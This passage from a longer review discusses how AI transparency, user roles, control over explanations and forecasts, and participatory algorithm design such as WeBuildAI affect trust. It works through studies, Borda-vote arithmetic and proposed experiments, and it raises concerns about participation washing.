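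However, the explanations were a weak test. Each was a sentence with the name of a statistical method, such as clustering, and a claim that it had performed well. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues accept that the jargon may have been too difficult for participants, who could hardly weigh evidence they didn't understand.

The stakes also came from the scenario rather than the participant's own situation. In the hiring scenario, participants imagined being the employer choosing whom to interview, although the candidates had more to lose. The experiment did not measure general attitudes toward AI either, so it cannot show whether explanations weakened the link between those attitudes and trust.

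Another approach is to make the disclosure more relevant. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on using language models for health information. The researchers varied whether a warning about the risks was general or specific to health, and whether it explained why the models make such mistakes. They predicted that a more specific warning and an explanation would each lower trust, and that an explanation would also make people more confident in deciding when to rely on the answers. A company that judged its warnings only by their effect on trust would count lower trust as a failure, even if users had been trusting the model too much.

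A system can also make an issue feel more personal than it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) treats tailoring an answer to the user's situation as a way to prompt central-route processing, because people think harder about a message that seems to concern them. But a chatbot could mention a user's job and debts while giving her bad advice, and she might then pay close attention to an argument she cannot check.

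The Missouri design would suit a more direct test because researchers can randomly assign how soon an issue will affect students, which they can't do with existing attitudes. Suppose a university plans to use AI to award scholarships. Researchers could measure students' attitudes toward AI a few weeks in advance, then tell half of them that the system will start next year and half that it will start in ten years. Within each half, some students would learn only that the system exists. Others would also read a good disclosure, with error rates and a way to appeal. The rest would instead read a disclosure of the same length with no useful information, so that length could not act as a cue.

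The experiment would need a large sample, because a three-way interaction is usually even harder to detect than a two-way one. The researchers would also have to vary the system's accuracy to find out whether the students' trust was deserved. If the theory is right, an honest disclosure should change trust more, in either direction, among students who could apply for a scholarship next year.

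## How a user's role, control and part in the design affect trust

Information about an AI system should be more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a loan officer who can overrule the bank's model. Users' jobs, their control over the system and their part in designing it may therefore all change how transparency affects their trust.

### Operators and end users

An operator runs or supervises a system, while an end user only deals with what it produces. *Trust Me, I'm Transparent* (Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in an online study with 335 people. Participants rated imaginary AI systems at two levels of risk, before and after seeing a "transparency interface" that described how a system works in general but did not explain any single output.

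The interface made the systems seem more competent to everyone, whatever their role or the level of risk. Only the operators trusted the systems more afterwards, and the interface hardly changed how willing anyone was to accept them.

Jantzen and colleagues also tested whether perceived competence explained the link between the interface and trust. For operators, it explained the whole effect: the interface made a system look more competent, and operators trusted competent-looking systems more. For end users, it explained only part of the link. Since their trust did not change overall, something else about the interface probably lowered it. Suppose the interface raises perceived competence by 0.4 points in both groups, and each extra point of competence adds 0.5 points of trust. Operators then gain 0.2 points of trust. End users gain the same 0.2 points from perceived competence, but if something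 else about the interface lowers their trust by 0.2 points, there is no overall change.

That something might be a reminder of how little they can do about the system, or doubt about whose interests it serves. An operator can reasonably care most about whether the system performs well, but someone affected by it also has to consider whether to trust the organisation.

The study compared ratings from before and after people saw the interface, but had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing it. Some of the rise in perceived competence may therefore come from repeating the questions. Repetition doesn't easily explain why only operators' trust rose. A simpler explanation is that the interface suited operators better. The study is part of a German project that, according to the University of Stuttgart's *AI cockpit enables better control over artificial intelligence* (2025),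 builds tools to help people understand and control an AI system's decisions, which is an operator's job.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues built a prototype of a smart charge point for electric cars that disclosed its use of AI, and studied how experts and citizens understood AI transparency. Citizens found transparency a burden. This isn't surprising if a driver wants to charge her car and go home, and there is no other charge point on the street. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote Amitai Etzioni's remark that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil".

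### Control over the explanation

Letting people choose whether to read an explanation can lighten the burden. *Why should I trust you?*, by Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, reports two experiments on this with invented companies. In the first, 249 people got a health plan from a website called FitAI, with an explanation of either 55 or 120 words. The longer explanation made people feel they understood the system slightly better. It also gave them more "assurance", roughly the sense that the company was protecting their privacy and security and dealing with them honestly.

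Only the second experiment varied users' control. An insurance website, CoverAI, recommended car insurance to 235 people. A short explanation (53 words) listed the factors behind the recommendation in order of importance, and a long one (398 words) also described how the system calculated the risk. Half the participants saw the explanation automatically, while the rest had to press a button marked "Read the explanation". The table gives the participants' average ratings of how well they understood the system.

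| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Behind a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

Extra detail raised perceived understanding by 0.26 points when the explanation appeared automatically, but lowered it by 0.05 when people had to request the explanation. Nizette and colleagues had predicted the reverse, reasoning that people get more out of information they choose to see. Perhaps some participants never pressed the button to see the explanation, so its length (53 or 398 words) could not affect them.

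The loss may not matter much for trust. Assurance predicted people's trust in the system's competence much better than perceived understanding did (0.58 against 0.18), and the button did not significantly weaken the link between detail and assurance. But the button's estimated effects on the two links were not far apart (−0.51 for understanding and −0.35 for assurance), so the experiment doesn't establish that control affects only the link between detail and understanding. The button also gave people fairly little control. Those who had it rated their control over the explanation at 3.33, against 2.84 for those without it, and neither group could change the insurance on offer.

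### Control over the output

Letting people change the output has a much larger effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's tendency to abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when they make bigger ones themselves. Participants predicted how real American high school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. All learned that a statistical model was available and that it was off by 17.5 places on average. Most then chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

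| If they chose the model, participants could... | First experiment (288 people) | Second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| change nothing | 32% chose it | 47% chose it |
| move each forecast by up to 2 places | – | 68% |
| move each forecast by up to 5 places | – | 71% |
| move each forecast by up to 10 places | 76% | 71% |
| overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Being able to change the forecast at all mattered far more than the size of the change. Participants who could move a forecast by up to two places moved it by 1.33 places on average, a very small change compared with the typical error of 17.5.

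Choosing the model shows reliance on it, but Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in people's confidence in the model in these two experiments. They did find differences in a third experiment, with 818 people. Everyone had to use the model for the first ten forecasts, but only half could adjust it. Those who could were more satisfied with the process and thought better of the model relative to themselves. When everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of this group chose the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of the others. Part of the difference may be because people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they weren't reminded how bad their own might be.

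The extra reliance was justified here because the model forecast better than the people did. In the second round, participants who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 places on average. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who could adjust them by at most ten places were off by 17.9, about the same as the model alone. Letting people adjust a bad model could do harm. If a model is off by 35 places and a person by 25, a two-place adjustment can reduce the model's error to 33 at best, but the chance to make it might still persuade her to give up her own better forecasts.

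The effect also occurs with human advisers, so it has little to do with AI as such. In a further study, being able to adjust forecasts by five places raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike committing to any adviser they know to be fallible unless they can change the advice.

A bank could easily give its loan officers this sort of control, for example by letting them move a score by 20 points. The equivalent for a language model is less clear, because the model may answer any question in any words. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) surveys methods for giving users a say over properties such as privacy and accuracy, and describes involving end users as still a practical challenge.

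### Building an allocation algorithm together

Besides adjusting a model's forecasts, which leaves the model unchanged, people can help decide what it should aim for. They did this at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff used to pick the recipient of each donation by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly. But donors tend to be in richer areas, so sending food to needier places can mean longer drives for the volunteers, and people have to judge how much extra driving is justified because no calculation can settle that.

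In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked 23 staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations, over the course of a year, who should get donated food. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and chose one from each pair. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose which of the two models represented them better. Ten chose the model learned from their answers, and five chose the one they had written.

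For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and votes on that person's behalf. Participants thought that the groups should have unequal influence, and on average gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The votes are then combined by the Borda rule, which awards points for every position in a ranking. With three candidates, a vote gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose everyone within a group agrees:

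| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A |

Pantry A gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points, B gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143, and C gets 24 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 46. B wins, although the largest group preferred A. A staff member sees the top twelve candidates and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

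Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that got the least food would have received about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% when staff chose. The typical donation would have gone to a poorer area and travelled 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

In interviews, participants said that including several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight of them came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were.

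The participants were volunteers, and the 15 who completed every session had spent a lot of time with the researchers. No comparison group received the same algorithm without helping to build it. Participation and trust went together in Pittsburgh, but the interviews can't show how much of the trust came from participation, or which part of the experience produced it.

### Four reasons why taking part might raise trust

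People who help build a system may understand it better. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated decisions, but came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing the work that went into the models and how well they predicted the volunteer's own answers. That is a sensible reason to change one's mind. A donor's catering manager trusted the algorithm partly because he had got to know the researchers, which is a weaker reason because liking the researchers doesn't show that their software works well.

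A second possibility is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", with or without a legal claim to it. People tend to think well of what they have made. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred the scoring rule he had written, even though it matched only 76% of his answers to a fresh set of comparisons and the learned model matched 90%. He said that policy should come from principles, not case-by-case reactions. That is a reasonable argument, but attachment to his own rule would have led him to the same choice.

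People may also trust a decision because they consider the procedure fair, as Kizilcec suggested about the learners with disappointing grades. One volunteer thought a collectively built algorithm more trustworthy than one that staff had devised "in a closed bubble". She was also the participant whose trust in the charity fell, after she saw from each group's average model that staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. She concluded that staff had different principles from hers. Seeing the people behind the system therefore lowered her trust in the organisation, but she still trusted the algorithm because everyone had built it, and both reactions seem reasonable.

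Finally, participation may improve the system itself, giving people good reason to trust it more. Those affected often know things that developers don't. Lee and colleagues give the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities, but they overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped the plan after protests. In Pittsburgh, the staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that many did not.

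Dekker and colleagues make a similar case in *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, drawing on the development of a tool that estimates a refugee camp's population to help plan supplies. They argue that most calls for transparency and regulation deal with algorithms that are already built, whereas designing an algorithm with the people concerned can make it more accountable from the start.

However, the Pittsburgh study compared the collective algorithm with staff choosing by hand, not with an algorithm that the researchers designed alone, so its results don't show that participation improved the algorithm. Any program without a dispatcher's habits might have spread the food more widely, and one that picked recipients at random did. On a scale from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation gets them all), the staff's choices scored 68, the collective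 algorithm 42 and the random program 32. The random program ignored need, so it was not a better policy.

An experiment could separate the four reasons. Suppose some people build an algorithm together and others only receive it, so its quality is the same for everyone. Suppose also that the outsiders rate their trust at 3.0 out of 5 if they learn nothing about the algorithm, 3.2 if they learn how it works, and 3.7 if they also learn that people like them decided what it should aim for, while the builders rate theirs at 4.0. Understanding would then add 0.2 points, a fair procedure 0.5, and taking part the remaining 0.3, perhaps through a sense of ownership. To test whether participation had improved the product, other outsiders could receive an algorithm that experts had designed alone, without learning anything about it, and their ratings could be compared with those of the uninformed outsiders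 in the first group. Similar comparisons could show how much the design workshops at SalesCorp contributed to the sellers' greater use of Kuro.

### Participation without power

If people trust a system because someone asked for their opinion, an organisation can gain their trust by asking and then ignore the answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues call involvement without real influence "participation washing", and describe it as a long-standing problem that has carried over into civic AI.

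The forecasting experiments give this worry some support. Nearly as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, so an organisation that wants people to use its system has little reason to offer them more control. The experiments differ from token participation, though, because Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how much they could change, and the changes counted. Someone who later finds out that nobody read her suggestions may well trust the organisation less than if it had never asked for them.

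Whether a participant learns that the staff's priorities differ from hers depends on what the organisation lets her see. The disappointed volunteer in Pittsburgh found this out only because the researchers showed her the models. If they had shown her only the final recommendations and a thank-you note, she would probably have trusted the charity as much as before.

Participants' votes counted in *WeBuildAI*, but their power was limited. They decided how to weigh the factors, while the researchers drew up the final list from earlier interviews, keeping factors that people had mentioned often and that had reliable data. Whoever chooses how to ask participants for their preferences may also influence the answers. One member of staff put travel time first when she compared pairs of recipients, a task that reminded her of her daily work, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote down a rule.

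The people who eat the food had the most to lose, but they had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Young, in *Participatory AI*, argues that affected communities should first say what their problems are, and developers should then work on those. Under that approach, the food pantries' clients might have asked for something other than an allocation algorithm.

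An outsider can learn very little about users' role or control from the word "participatory" alone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects under that name vary widely and lack shared principles. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish functional empowerment, where a government builds AI that helps citizens with everyday tasks, from democratic empowerment, where citizens take part in designing the government's own systems. For example, a chatbot that helps someone fill in a benefits form provides functional empowerment but gives her no say in the rules for who gets the benefit.

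Most of the proposed safeguards aim to give participants real power and let them check that they have it. Lee and colleagues, drawing on research about public participation in government, say that an organisation should first settle which issues participants will decide and how their views will affect the outcome. Afterwards it should show them what difference they made, a step that organisations often skip. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people need enough knowledge of data and technology to take part, and that libraries could provide neutral places for it. The strongest form of participation they discuss would give marginalised communities ways to investigate and contest an AI system, and even to have it dismantled. An organisation that refuses to consider dismantling a system excludes participants from the most important decision, which is whether the system should exist.

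When people participate by voting, anyone with the records can measure a group's influence by recounting without its votes. In the example of the three pantries, B beat A by 143 points to 111. Without the recipient organisations' 24 votes, A would have won by 111 to 95, so those votes decided where the food went. Without the donors' 11 votes, B would still have won, by 132 to 111. Repeating this for a year's donations would show how many decisions each group had changed. A group that changed none either agreed with everyone else or had only a token role, and its rankings would show which.

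The bank could do the same with the cut-off by inviting a panel of past applicants, including some it had refused, to vote on it alongside the bank's managers. It could then publish both the cut-off chosen by the vote and the one the managers would have chosen alone. If the two were identical year after year, applicants would have good reason to question whether the panel had any influence.
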